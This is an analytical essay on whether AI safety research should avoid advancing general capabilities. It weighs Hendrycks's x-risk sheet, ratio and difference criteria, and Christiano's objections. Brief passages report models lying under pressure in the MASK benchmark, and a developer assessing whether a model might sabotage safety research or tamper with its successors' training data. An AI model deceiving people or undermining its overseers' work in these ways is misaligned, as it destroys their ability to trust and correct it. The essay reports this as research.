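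Bostrom's protective technologies were mostly separate from the dangers they guarded against. For example, a better vaccine or mask doesn't make a virus spread faster. But many AI safety methods change the dangerous technology itself, so the same change to a model's weights can make it both safer and more capable. In Sandberg's terms, these methods are safety technologies rather than defensive ones. Anomaly detection on a finished model is closer to a defensive technology, since it is separate from the model.

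Researchers can't avoid this difficulty just by adding external safeguards. Sandberg thinks shaping an intelligent system's motivations is far more feasible than containing an unruly one. Hendrycks and Mazeika also want engineers to build safety in early, and cite an estimate from a report for the US Department of Defense that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. Early design decisions are also the most likely to affect what a model can do.

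A government can compare a vaccine programme with research on biological weapons, whereas a safety researcher usually compares two modest projects that may each advance both safety and capabilities a little. To help with this choice, Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote an "x-risk sheet", a 15-item questionnaire that researchers can fill in for a paper. Six items concern the balance between safety and capabilities. For instance, researchers have to describe how their own work could speed up capabilities and check whether it makes progress on tasks that capability researchers normally study. They also have to consider whether general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts how well people do the task, because improving a model at such a task is more likely to involve making it smarter in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't treat any single answer as decisive.

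None of the 15 items covers when the safety method has to be ready, although Bostrom's principle was about the order in which technologies arrive. A researcher who follows the minimal-externalities rule would choose the same projects whether very capable AI was three years away or thirty, even though some of them could not be finished in three.

The largest change is that the goal is no longer to slow dangerous technology but only to avoid speeding it up. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom wanted to delay dangerous technologies, and he argued that if a country insisted on developing advanced nanotechnology without adequate regulation, other countries might have to stop it by force. A machine learning researcher has no comparable power over a competitor and can only decline to help.

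Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against a "safety vs. capabilities" framing. They want safety and capability researchers to collaborate, as security engineers do with other software engineers, and they don't ask capability researchers to stop. In the notation of the previous section, treating AI as one of Bostrom's dangerous technologies would mean lowering dC_AI/dt as well as raising dC_control/dt. (Bostrom did not propose this in 2002, since he wanted superintelligence early.) Under the minimal-externalities rule, researchers try to raise dC_control/dt without changing dC_AI/dt.

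This makes the rule much easier to follow, since a researcher needs nobody else's agreement. But it also means the rule can't help if capabilities are already advancing too fast for any realistic amount of safety research to keep up. In that case somebody has to slow capabilities down, and safety researchers won't do that by choosing their own projects carefully.

### Problems that need more capable models

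One objection to the rule is that some safety problems are hard to study until models become more capable. For example, researchers can't easily learn how to catch a skilful deceiver by experimenting on a model that can't deceive anybody. On this view, safety researchers sometimes have to improve a capability such as reasoning before they can do their safety work.

Hendrycks himself gives the example of an AI system that splits a large task among other agents, which may then pursue their own parts at the expense of the whole, as a department of a company might. He wrote in 2022 that capabilities would have to advance before researchers could make much progress on this problem.

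Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that others will build the more capable models anyway, and that safety researchers have plenty of other problems to work on until they can use those models. Hendrycks and Woodside allow that if safety work ever became impossible without further capability gains, there would be more reason to accept them. But they consider it neither cautious nor necessary to spend years working on capabilities to start on a safety problem.

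As predicted, others built the models, and they did so quickly. By April 2026 Mythos Preview could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days, and Anthropic used it extensively as an autonomous agent. The company's researchers could study a system that people relied on for real work, looking for worrying behaviour during training and testing how well the model kept secrets.

The part about using the models afterwards has held up less well. Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview inside the company first, then gave access to a small set of outside customers, and did not release it generally. Experiments on weaker models are an imperfect substitute. In earlier work with Claude Sonnet 4 models, Anthropic tried to produce misaligned models and found that small changes to its normal training didn't readily lead to coherent or subtle misalignment. It warned that this finding might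 not carry over to Mythos Preview, which was much more capable. An outside researcher with only the older models would have no way to check whether their own findings carried over.

The wait may be fairly short. By November 2026 outsiders were testing a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, on their own work. But researchers who can only use a finished product can't examine its weights or see what happens when the training changes. A delay of months can also matter if the danger begins with use inside the company. Anthropic assessed, among other risks, whether a model might undermine safety research or tamper with the data used to train its successors, and either could happen without a public release.

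In 2026 the reply still gives safety researchers a reason not to advance capabilities themselves. A university group without access to a leading model is very unlikely to build one, and if it published a better training method, the companies with the most computing power could probably benefit from it more than the group could. Such a group needs access to existing models, ideally including their weights. Researchers inside the leading companies may already have that access, and their colleagues are building the next model.

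The reply is weaker for abilities that few customers would pay for. Companies have strong reasons to improve coding and reasoning, but perhaps not to build a system that is good at moral philosophy, so safety researchers who need one may have to develop it themselves. In that case, Hendrycks advises starting from models' existing capabilities and limiting the work to moral philosophy, because building a system that is good at research in general would create a very large capability externality.

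## The safety-capabilities ratio

To follow the minimal-externalities rule, researchers need to know how much a project changes general capabilities. To judge the project as a whole, they also need to know how much it improves safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure both but don't give a formula for the safety-capabilities ratio. Several formulas fit their description, and the choice of formula can change which of two projects looks better.

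### Models A, B and C

Hendrycks and Mazeika explain capability externalities by plotting three imaginary models on a graph of a safety metric against general capabilities. With made-up numbers, the baseline A might score 60 for capabilities and 40 for safety. B is safer and might score 60 and 50, while C is both safer and more capable and might score 70 and 50. A paper that reported only the safety metric would present B and C as equally good, since each gains 10 points over A.

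Hendrycks and Mazeika add that C doesn't improve the balance between safety and capabilities, presumably because they compare its safety score with what a model of its capabilities would have scored anyway. If models generally gain one point of safety for each point of capability, any model with a capability score of 70 will score about 50 for safety, and the researcher who built C has done nothing for safety that a capability researcher wouldn't have done. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety research to do better than this default.

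They recommend that researchers first measure how much their method improves its safety metric, such as accuracy on adversarial inputs. Researchers should then measure whether the method can raise general capabilities. For this they suggest two measures that tend to correlate with general capabilities, rewards in Atari video games and accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The second measurement is difficult because it concerns what people could do with a method, and an experiment shows only what the method did to one model. A training technique that leaves a small model's accuracy unchanged might raise a larger model's accuracy, or might raise accuracy once somebody adjusts the technique for that purpose.

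### The trend line for anomaly detection

Hendrycks and Mazeika try this on anomaly detection. A detector scores each input by how unusual it looks, and an operator sets a threshold above which the system raises an alarm. A low threshold catches more anomalies but causes more false alarms. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged at every possible threshold, then measure the area under the curve. This area is called the AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%.

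Ordinary ImageNet models that classify photographs more accurately also tend to have a higher AUROC. Hendrycks and Woodside extended this trend line to 100% accuracy and found that the AUROC would be only about 88%.

A detector with an AUROC of 88% would make a poor alarm. Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow two bell curves of the same width, and the operator accepts false alarms on 5% of normal inputs. The detector then catches only about half of the anomalies. If one input in 1,000 is anomalous, 100,000 inputs will produce roughly 50 correct alarms, 50 missed anomalies and 5,000 false alarms. A detector with an AUROC of 99% would catch about 95 of the 100 anomalies at the same false alarm rate.

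The 88% figure is an extrapolation, and the real relationship could stop being linear before accuracy reaches 100%. The line also shows only the average trend. According to Hendrycks, some common ways of improving models, such as mixup (training on blends of two images), make anomaly detection worse.

If the trend is roughly a straight line, we can write it as

safety = a + b × capability,

where a is the height of the line and b is its slope. A capability researcher moves a model along the line. To get an AUROC much above 88%, somebody has to raise a or b. Hendrycks (2023), in *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, describes how easy it is to pass off a move along the line as safety work. A researcher trains on ten times as much data, sees the anomaly-detection score go up and publishes the result as progress in safety. He thinks safety researchers should look for desirable properties that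 models won't gain just from getting bigger.

Raising a improves safety by the same amount at every level of capability, while raising b makes other people's capability gains improve safety more. *Safetywashing* recommends judging safety techniques partly by whether they raise b, since researchers can move on to other problems once safety improves with scale. However, a higher b also makes it easier to present a capability gain as safety research.

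Not all safety benchmarks track general capabilities. *Safetywashing* found that around half of the benchmarks it examined were closely tied to them. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that models' scores on two knowledge tests correlated with success at simulated retail tasks but not consistently with safety. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which scores answers for physical and social harm, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but slightly worse, by 0.09, on harm.

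Where there is no trend, b is about zero, so any method that raises the safety score is above the line, even if it also raises capabilities enormously. Comparing a method with the trend can show that its safety gain is more than a by-product of capability, but not that the gain was worth the added capability.

### Three criteria

Let S be the amount by which a project changes safety and C the amount by which it changes general capabilities. There are at least three ways to compare projects:

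- *Ratio*: prefer the project with the higher S/C.
- *Difference*: prefer the project with the higher S − XC. Here X is an exchange rate, the number of units of safety that would make up for one unit of capability.
- *Near-zero requirement*: consider only projects with C close to zero, and prefer the one with the highest S.

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend improving the ratio to researchers in general and near-zero externalities to those who want to be more cautious. Christiano argued for the difference in an online exchange with Hendrycks, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. (He subtracted the effect on timelines instead of the capability gain itself, so his version assumes that somebody has already worked out how much sooner advanced AI would arrive.) His example has two projects, with units chosen so that one unit of either kind takes about the same labour to discover:

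| | Project 1 | Project 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain, S | 1 | 10 |
| Capability gain, C | 0 | 1 |
| Ratio, S/C | Undefined, or infinite as C shrinks to zero | 10 |
| Difference, S − XC | 1 | 10 − X |
| Is C near zero? | Yes | No |

Project 1 has the better ratio if we treat 1/0 as infinite, and it is the only one that meets the near-zero requirement. Project 2 is better by the difference if X < 9, because 10 − X is then greater than 1. If X is between 9 and 10, Project 2 still does more good than harm, but its net benefit is smaller than Project 1's. If X is above 10, Project 2 is worse than doing nothing.

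Christiano thinks Project 2 is better, so he must think that a unit of capability does less than nine times as much harm as a unit of safety does good. He said he hadn't seen reasonable rough estimates from the safety community to support so much emphasis on capability externalities, and he guessed that safety researchers speed up the field very little. Hendrycks agreed that improving the ratio is the underlying goal but thought aiming for minimal externalities leads to better decisions in practice.

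The difference becomes the near-zero requirement when X is extremely large. If X is 1,000, a capability gain of 0.01 cancels out 10 units of safety. Researchers who follow the requirement don't have to estimate X, but they make the same choices as someone who has estimated it to be very high. They may have good reasons to do this, such as distrust of their own estimates, but people who think X is about 2 will think the requirement rules out worthwhile projects.

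### Problems with the ratio

The ratio is undefined when C is zero, the case Hendrycks and Mazeika like best. If we call it infinite, every project without externalities beats every project with them, however small its safety gain. The problem is worse when C is negative, as it is for adversarial training that lowers a model's accuracy. If two projects both change capabilities by −1 and have safety gains of 10 and 1, their ratios are −10 and −1, so the project that does less for safety has the higher ratio.

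Health economists have run into the same problem with the cost of a new treatment divided by its extra benefit. *A Markov computer simulation model of the economics of neuromuscular blockade*, a study of a treatment for severe lung failure, points out that this means dividing by zero when two drugs work equally well. The usual remedy is a difference. Eckermann (2024), in *Aligning opportunity cost and net benefit criteria*, writes the net benefit of a treatment as

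λΔE − ΔC,

where ΔE is the extra health, ΔC is the extra cost (money here, not capability) and λ is the amount of money that a unit of health is worth. This still ranks treatments sensibly when the effect is zero or changes sign. Net benefits also add up. A group that did both of Christiano's projects would get 1 + (10 − X) = 11 − X, whereas adding their ratios would mean nothing.

The ratio also ignores scale. A project with S = 0.01 and C = 0.0001 has a ratio of 100 and ranks above Project 2, although it contributes only a thousandth as much to safety. A researcher who can finish only one should probably choose Project 2, unless X is about 10 or more.

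Then there is the choice of units. Multiplying every safety score by ten makes all the ratios ten times larger and doesn't change the order of the projects. But often there are several reasonable scales that don't differ only by a constant factor. For example, take two made-up anomaly-detection projects, P and Q:

| | Project P | Project Q |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 80% to 88% | 95% to 98% |
| Accuracy | 76% to 78% | 76% to 77% |
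| Ratio of gains in percentage points | 8/2 = 4 | 3/1 = 3 |
| Ratio of percentage cuts in error | 40/8.3 = 4.8 | 60/4.2 = 14.4 |

P has the higher ratio in percentage points. Q has a much higher ratio if we measure the share of remaining errors that each project removes, which may be more relevant for a system that has to be extremely reliable. The difference depends on units too. If we count capability in tenths of a point, X has to be ten times smaller. But anyone who uses the difference has to state X, and therefore take some view of how much each kind of gain matters, whereas someone who reports only a ratio can avoid the question.

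Measurement error matters most for the projects that the minimal-externalities rule favours. Wang and colleagues used a fixed set of 500 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, as part of their measure of capability. For a model that gets 80% right, the standard error on 500 questions is about 1.8 percentage points. If a method has S = 5 and a measured C of 0.5, its ratio is 10, but the true C could easily be 2, which would give a ratio of 2.5, or −1, which would give −5. A capability gain described as "near zero" may therefore only be too small to detect. A hundred papers that each add an undetectable tenth of a point could together add 10 points, if their effects are cumulative.

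### What the ratio is still good for

When C is positive, S − XC > 0 is equivalent to S/C > X, so the ratio is the highest exchange rate at which a project is still worth doing. This makes it useful when people disagree about X. If a paper reports a ratio of 10, someone who thinks X is 3 can conclude that the project was good on balance, while someone who thinks X is 20 can conclude that it was bad. However, the first person can't tell from the ratio whether another acceptable project would have been better.

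Ranking projects by their safety-capabilities ratio would also be right if capability gains themselves were in short supply. If safety researchers had agreed to advance capabilities by no more than 10 units in total, they would get the most safety by starting with the highest-ratio project and working down the list until they had used up the allowance. There is no such agreement, and safety researchers are mostly short of time. Christiano accounts for this in his example by assuming that both kinds of unit take the same amount of labour. When they don't, it makes sense to compare projects by S − XC per year of work.

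"Improving the ratio" could also mean raising the model's ratio of total safety to total capability, instead of the project's ratio. This reading can reverse the result of Christiano's example. If a model starts with 50 units each of safety and capability, Project 1 raises the ratio from 1 to 51/50 = 1.02 and Project 2 raises it to 60/51 ≈ 1.18, so Project 2 is better. But if the model starts with 50 units of safety and 1 of capability, Project 1 raises the ratio from 50 to 51/1 = 51 and Project 2 lowers it to 60/2 = 30, so Project 1 is better again.

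Treating the safety-capabilities ratio as a literal quotient requires a meaningful zero for capability, which current measures don't have. *Safetywashing* combines 12 capability benchmarks into a single score using their first principal component, the combination along which models differ most. This component accounts for about 71% of the variation among chat models. The scores run from −7.56 for a small Qwen model to 4.85 for a large Mixtral model, and zero is the average of the models in the sample. Dividing a safety score by this capability score is therefore not meaningful, although subtracting one model's capability score from another's is.

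None of this shows how to find X. Health economists disagree about a similar threshold even though they can at least count money and years of life, which suggests that finding X will be difficult. Using British figures from 2013, Eckermann calculates that the health service should pay up to £1,729 for an extra year of life in full health. Others base the threshold on the services that new treatments actually displace, and the same figures then give £12,713, more than seven times as much. The study of neuromuscular blockade tried values from $0 to $100,000 instead of choosing one. Safety researchers could do the same and report the values of X for which their project would be worthwhile.

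### The choice of safety metric

A project can look good by any of these criteria because of a badly chosen S. Calibration has a particularly clear example, and the mathematics is simple. Suppose a model answers questions and states its confidence c in each answer, and let p(c) be how often it is right when it states that confidence. The Brier score for its answers is the average squared gap between c and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It splits into two parts:

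Brier score = E[(p(c) − c)²] + E[p(c)(1 − p(c))],

where E stands for the average over all the answers. The first part is the calibration error. The second gets smaller as the model gets more accurate, provided it is right more than half the time. Lower scores are better for both.

A model that is right 60% of the time and always assigns 60% confidence to its answers is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A second model is right 95% of the time but always assigns 85% confidence. Its Brier score is 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0575, which is much better, although its calibration is worse. Replacing the first model with the second looks like a big gain in safety if S is the improvement in Brier score, but a loss if S is the improvement in calibration error.

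The same thing happens with real models. *Safetywashing* found that chat models' Brier scores on MMLU, scored so that higher means better calibration, correlated 95.5% with accuracy. The correlation was only 20.1% for RMS calibration error, which is the square root of the first part of the Brier score.

One remedy is to compare methods only on the same model, where the Brier score may isolate calibration well enough. *Safetywashing* argues that researchers are unlikely to keep to such a rule once a metric becomes popular. Early work on robustness to corrupted images used metrics that controlled for capabilities, but later work moved away from them. The paper therefore recommends metrics that control for capabilities by design, as RMS calibration error does. This seems right for calibration, where the formula shows what to remove, but most safety goals have no such formula.

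### What belongs in C

Hendrycks counts only general capabilities that researchers can measure. In computer vision this mainly means accuracy on ImageNet, because it predicts performance on other tasks so well. A method that improves adversarial robustness and lowers ImageNet accuracy therefore has no capability externality. He accepts that robustness research could become the best way to raise accuracy. Many capability researchers would then take it up, and he thinks safety researchers should move to something else.

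Christiano objected that this leaves out much of what makes safety research useful to companies. Many companies can't use machine learning for certain jobs because it is too unreliable, so any robustness research that works in practice will remove an obstacle to selling it. He made the same point even more strongly about honesty, since a company like Google will hesitate to release a product that confidently states falsehoods. He thought interpretability often has side effects too, particularly when it reveals what models are actually doing.

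Christiano thought that if safety researchers avoided all this work, they would give up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays. He objected partly that people use "capabilities" to mean anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term, and that the case for avoidance is especially weak under such a broad definition.

Part of the disagreement about honesty is over what the word means. A model that sincerely "believes" a falsehood and repeats it is honest in Hendrycks's sense, and research on honesty wouldn't stop it from doing so. There is evidence that models can become more accurate without becoming more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tested whether 27 models would lie under pressure and found that those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest, with a rank correlation of about −0.6 between computing power and honesty.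 But Christiano's point still applies to calibration, which Hendrycks also counts as a safety goal. A model that expresses uncertainty instead of stating something false is easier to sell, even if it has no more knowledge than before.

Hendrycks replied that commercial value differs from general capability. He and Woodside had already granted that people are more likely to deploy a system they consider safe, so a pure safety improvement could bring dangerous AI closer. They considered this effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. They also thought the same objection would apply to talking about existential risk, which draws attention to AI and might attract investment, and that it would be self-defeating to stop talking about the risk for that reason.

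We can put both effects into one formula by scoring a project as

S − XC − YV,

where V is the increase in commercial value and Y is the harm done per unit of it. Hendrycks's position is then that YV is usually small enough to ignore. Christiano seems to agree about that, since he also thought that making products more viable through safety research speeds up progress very little. But he thinks XC is usually small as well. If a researcher may make a product much easier to sell because the effect on the field is slight, it is hard to see why an equally slight effect through a benchmark score should rule a project out. Hendrycks can answer that benchmark scores are at least measurable, and that general capability is the main thing driving AI development, which makes it the better thing to watch.

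One of Hendrycks's own examples suggests that V isn't always negligible. He blamed an alignment team's work on InstructGPT, a language model trained with RLHF, for hastening ChatGPT, making Google more competitive and attracting billions of dollars of investment. In his account, much of the harm comes from a successful product and the reaction of investors and competitors, which a researcher measuring only general capabilities would have missed.

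*Progress in OODR will mostly be used to help roll out more* is about out-of-distribution robustness (OODR), meaning reliability on inputs unlike the training data. Suppose a company will release a product as soon as it handles 99% of unusual cases correctly. Better robustness research lets the product reach 99% a year earlier, but the product is no more reliable when it is released. The research does make the released product more reliable if the company has a fixed release date, or if a regulator raises the required standard as methods improve. The safety benefit of the same laboratory result can therefore be large or almost zero, depending on how companies decide when to release.

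## Why the rule says avoid instead of trade

Hendrycks agrees that research should ultimately be judged by the balance between safety and capabilities. By that standard, a large safety gain can justify a small capability gain, so a researcher who turns down every project that advances capabilities will sometimes turn down the better one. He still recommends keeping capability gains near zero, because he thinks researchers who judge each trade on its merits will make worse choices overall than researchers who don't trade at all.

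### Criterion and procedure

His argument uses a distinction from moral philosophy. A criterion of rightness is what makes an act right, and a decision procedure is the method people should use to decide what to do. For example, utilitarians typically hold that an act is right if it leads to at least as much well-being as any alternative. Suppose a utilitarian has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday and then gets an invitation to the beach. They could estimate everyone's well-being with and without the broken promise. But the estimate is difficult, they would like it to favour the beach, and nobody could rely on a friend who redid the calculation every weekend. They will probably do more good by keeping their promises, even if they occasionally keep one they should have broken.

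Hendrycks judges research by its safety-capabilities ratio, but in practice he recommends that researchers keep capability externalities to a minimum. He can therefore admit that a particular project with a capability externality would have been worth doing, and still advise them not to look for such projects.

One of his reasons is that a researcher has to guess how much a project will help safety and what other people will do with the method. The guess is likely to be biased, since people want to believe in the work they enjoy, companies can make a lot of money from more capable models, and a laboratory with strong competitors has an extra reason to believe its next capability gain will be good for safety.

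*Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a project proposal posted online, similarly suggested that safety researchers might be unworried about advancing capabilities because they wanted to continue their research whatever the arguments, and because nobody around them was worried either. It proposed that one to four people study the question properly, possibly for as long as two years. This suspicion is plausible, but the proposal didn't measure bias. Christiano suspects an error in the other direction, because he thinks people in the safety community tend to overestimate how much their research matters. Someone who does that will exaggerate both the harm of their capability gains and the benefit of their safety work.

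Hendrycks also wants a rule that suits the large safety field he and Woodside hoped for in *Pragmatic AI Safety*. A reviewer can run experiments to check, at least partly, whether a researcher has followed the instruction "avoid measurable gains in general capabilities". The instruction "pursue a capability if you expect it to reduce risk later" is harder to check because it depends on what the researcher expects, and almost anyone working on capabilities could sincerely say that they were following it.

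Bias also matters more than random error in a large field. Suppose 1,000 researchers each misjudge the value of their project by about 2 units, some too high and some too low. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the total error is typically about 2 × √1,000 ≈ 63 units. If every researcher is also 1 unit too optimistic, that adds 1,000 units, because shared optimism doesn't cancel out.

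The rule leaves some room for individual papers, because Hendrycks says externalities should be minimal for "research areas at scale". He accepts that researchers won't always meet the standard and wants stronger incentives for meeting it. He also says he might just be particularly risk-averse.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano replied that this looked like deontology applied where most of the good arguments for deontology don't hold. Deontology holds that some acts are wrong even when they would have better consequences than the alternatives. He said he was not much of an ends-justify-the-means person, so he wasn't objecting to moral rules in general.

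Christiano didn't list the arguments he had in mind, but three common arguments for rules are that they protect people's rights, let other people rely on us, and guard against self-serving judgement. The first two seem fairly weak here. A safety paper that brings advanced AI forward by a day breaks no promise and has no particular victim, although it does impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. Christiano may therefore be right about most of the arguments, but the third, which Hendrycks relies on, clearly applies.

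Christiano wants to settle the matter with rough quantitative estimates. He estimated that safety researchers who ignored capability externalities completely would speed up the field by less than 1%. Such estimates don't have to be precise to be useful. If a project's safety benefit looks 100 times as large as the harm from its capability gain, the researcher can be wrong by a factor of ten and still make the right decision. Estimates are much less helpful when the benefit and harm are close, which is also when a biased researcher is most likely to get the answer they want.

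### When a strict rule does better

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose each researcher chooses between a clean project, which has no capability externality, and a mixed project, which does. Half of the mixed projects are good and worth 12 units after subtracting the harm from their capability gains. The other half are bad and worth −8. Researchers always recognise a good mixed project, but they mistake a fraction q of the bad ones for good ones. If a clean project is worth A, researchers who use their judgement achieve on average

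½ × 12 + ½ × [q × (−8) + (1 − q) × A],

while researchers who follow the strict rule always get A. The strict rule is better when

q > (12 − A)/(A + 8).

The numbers are made up, but they show how much depends on the alternatives:

| Value of a clean project, A | The strict rule is better if researchers misjudge more than |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11% of bad projects |
| 5 | 54% of bad projects |
| 1 | Never better, even if they misjudge all of them |

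If clean projects are nearly as good as the best mixed ones, researchers lose little by avoiding mixed projects, and relying on even fairly good judgement isn't worth the risk. If clean projects achieve almost nothing, researchers should use their judgement even when it is terrible. Hendrycks is near the top of the table because he thinks there are plenty of valuable clean projects, while Christiano is near the bottom because he thinks avoiding mixed projects would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety.

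The result also depends on how common and how harmful the bad projects are. With A = 5, if only one mixed project in five is good, the threshold falls from 54% to about 13%. But if bad projects are worth −1 instead of −8, the strict rule is never better. So even people who adopt the rule to avoid making estimates need to know roughly how much harm capability externalities do. However, that estimate is needed only once for the whole field, and someone with no project to defend could make it.

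The strict rule also has some support because it requires less measurement. Ruling a project out requires measuring only its effect on capability, whereas a trade also requires measuring its effect on safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* points out that benchmarking has historically been linked with maximising capability, so researchers have had more practice at measuring capability than safety.

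A rule intended for thousands of researchers needs to be judged by what happens when thousands follow it, and a whole field may give up more than one researcher would by switching to work that avoids capability gains. Hendrycks and Mazeika rate problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability, but they warn that this framework suits an individual at the margin and not an entire research community. If everyone abandoned the crowded problems, those problems would become neglected. Minimizing capability externalities seems to have the same limitation. If one person gives up research on human feedback, little is lost as long as others continue it, but if every safety researcher gives it up, only people with other priorities will be left to do it.

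Researchers could also choose something between a strict rule and unaided judgement. They could require a margin, for instance by accepting a mixed project only if its estimated safety benefit is at least five times the estimated harm. That would correct for moderate optimism, though a determined optimist can always raise the estimate. Or they could ask someone with no stake in the project to decide.

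Christiano is more sympathetic to a narrower rule against deliberately scaling up models, or otherwise advancing capabilities, to study safety problems sooner. He thinks the case is complicated, but this is his best guess. The capability gain is larger when it is the aim of the work, and researchers can usually wait until others have built the more capable models. Most of the apparent value of starting early comes from easy discoveries that somebody could make just as well later, and researchers tend to overvalue being first. But a researcher who avoids every capability externality indefinitely will never make the easy discoveries in many areas. In terms of the model, the narrower rule is much easier to defend because the projects it excludes do more harm and the safety research is only delayed.

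### The x-risk sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika's x-risk sheet is the most developed attempt to turn this advice into something researchers can apply to a paper. Researchers answer two of its questions on the safety-capabilities balance in words:

- *Overview* (question 9). How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities? It is enough to argue that it improves safety and has no appreciable capability externalities.
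- *Red teaming* (question 10). How might the work speed up general capabilities or bring existential risks closer? This makes researchers argue against their own paper.

The other four have boxes, and a tick counts as evidence against the work:

- *General tasks* (question 11). Does the work make progress on tasks that capability researchers usually study?
- *General goals* (question 12). Does it improve, or facilitate research towards, any of a long list of general capabilities, such as reasoning, planning and efficiency?
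- *Correlation with general aptitude* (question 13). Do general cognitive ability or education strongly predict how well people do the task?
- *Safety via capabilities* (question 14). Does the work advance safety along with, or as a result of, other capabilities?

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five existing papers, including the one whose version of adversarial training became the standard. On question 9, they say the method makes models harder to attack but lowers "clean accuracy" (accuracy on unaltered images) and considerably raises the cost of training. Under question 10, they mention that other researchers have used adversarial training to improve the overall performance of language models. They left all four boxes blank, explaining that this improvement was a one-off with limited potential and not part of the paper.

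That answer is reasonable, but elsewhere Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to measure whether their method *can be used* to increase general capabilities, and by that standard the language model result counts. The sheet also doesn't specify a baseline. Suppose a later researcher reduces the compute needed for adversarial training and restores some of the lost accuracy. The new model is more capable than earlier robust models but may still be less capable than an ordinary one. Whether the gain counts as a capability externality depends on which of these models the researcher uses as the baseline.

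The baseline matters because the lost accuracy is also a problem for safety. In the first half of the sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika ticked a box indicating that adversarial training conflicts with competitive pressures. They note that most image classifiers in real use aren't adversarially trained because it lowers accuracy and adds cost and effort. A safety method with a negative capability externality easily passes the test, but it doesn't improve safety if nobody adopts it.

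Another of the five papers introduced Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text-based adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. Hendrycks, Mazeika and their colleagues labelled the morality of actions in the games and developed a method for reducing immoral behaviour. The sheet's answer to question 9 is that the games overlap with a collection researchers already had, so they add few new environments for developing an agent's raw abilities.

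The answer to question 10 is more awkward because it acknowledges that one part of the work "contributes to general capabilities research". To finish the experiments in a reasonable time, the researchers modified a popular software library so that it generated text from GPT-2, an early language model, more efficiently. Read literally, question 12 calls for ticking the efficiency box, but Hendrycks and Mazeika left it blank because the change was a minor part of the work and other tools already gave similar speed-ups, so its marginal impact was low.

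They were probably right about that. But "it's small, and others have already done it" is a case-by-case judgement about counterfactual impact, and the strict rule was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary. If this argument is acceptable for a software library, it is also acceptable for a training method that a competitor would soon have found.

On the sheet for a paper on anomaly detection, Hendrycks and Mazeika similarly mention that such work might help researchers choose more useful training examples, then leave question 12 blank because there had been little crossover so far. So in three of the five sheets, they describe a possible route to general capabilities and then explain why they didn't tick the box. This shows how easily an honest researcher can leave the boxes blank. It isn't evidence of bias, because each explanation is plausible and they chose the papers as examples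 of work that reduces risk.

In a passage about controlling AI systems, Hendrycks and Woodside contrast tax law, whose precise rules leave loopholes, with criminal law, in which a judge or jury interprets terms such as "intent". Words like "facilitate" in the x-risk sheet also need interpretation, but researchers interpret them for their own papers. The sheet therefore works better as disclosure than as a test. For example, readers of the Jiminy Cricket sheet learn about the faster text generation and can disagree about whether it matters.

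### Funders and prizes

Several funders and prize committees have adopted some version of the idea, though not the near-zero requirement. According to *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, an announcement for a workshop at a major machine learning conference, the organisers offered $50,000 in an early prize for papers that adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. Researchers had to engage with existing arguments about the risk or ways to reduce it, but they didn't have to show that their capability externalities were small.

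In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $20 million programme with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The call for proposals, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), excluded projects that increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of improving standard performance metrics, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. This exclusion doesn't cover a new safety method that also makes models much more capable, or a tool for understanding models that turns out to be more useful for improving them.

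NSF required applicants to describe their system, their notion of safety, their methods and how they would validate them, but not to estimate the effect on general capabilities. It also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, one of Hendrycks's main examples of work with minimal externalities. NSF clearly shared his concern about safety gains that are only capability gains, but it selected projects on other grounds too. It later announced awards of $10.9 million.

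The SafeBench competition came closer to the original idea, as might be expected of a competition run by the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit Hendrycks co-founded. The centre offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks between March 2024 and February 2025. According to *USD250K in prizes SafeBench competition announcement*, benchmarks had to "clearly delineate safety and capabilities", so that the competition would encourage progress in safety without also encouraging general capability gains. The centre's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports that eight of nearly 100 submissions won prizes. The judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be and how easy the measurements were to evaluate.

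Requiring benchmarks to separate safety from capabilities affects research indirectly. Such benchmarks make it harder to present a more capable model as a safer one, but researchers can still get a high score with a method that has large capability externalities.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, weighs the trade-off more openly. It wants "differential progress" on abilities that reliably help everyone, relative to abilities that are equally useful for deception or threats. For example, an agent that understands others better may be better at both cooperating with them and manipulating them. When the foundation assesses proposals, it considers the risk of contributing to more dangerous systems alongside impact, feasibility and neglectedness.

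The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) adds that the foundation is unlikely to fund research aimed at commercially valuable results, because such research can usually find other funding, not because it is dangerous. This policy may still exclude many of the same projects as a rule against capability externalities, since customers pay for capability.

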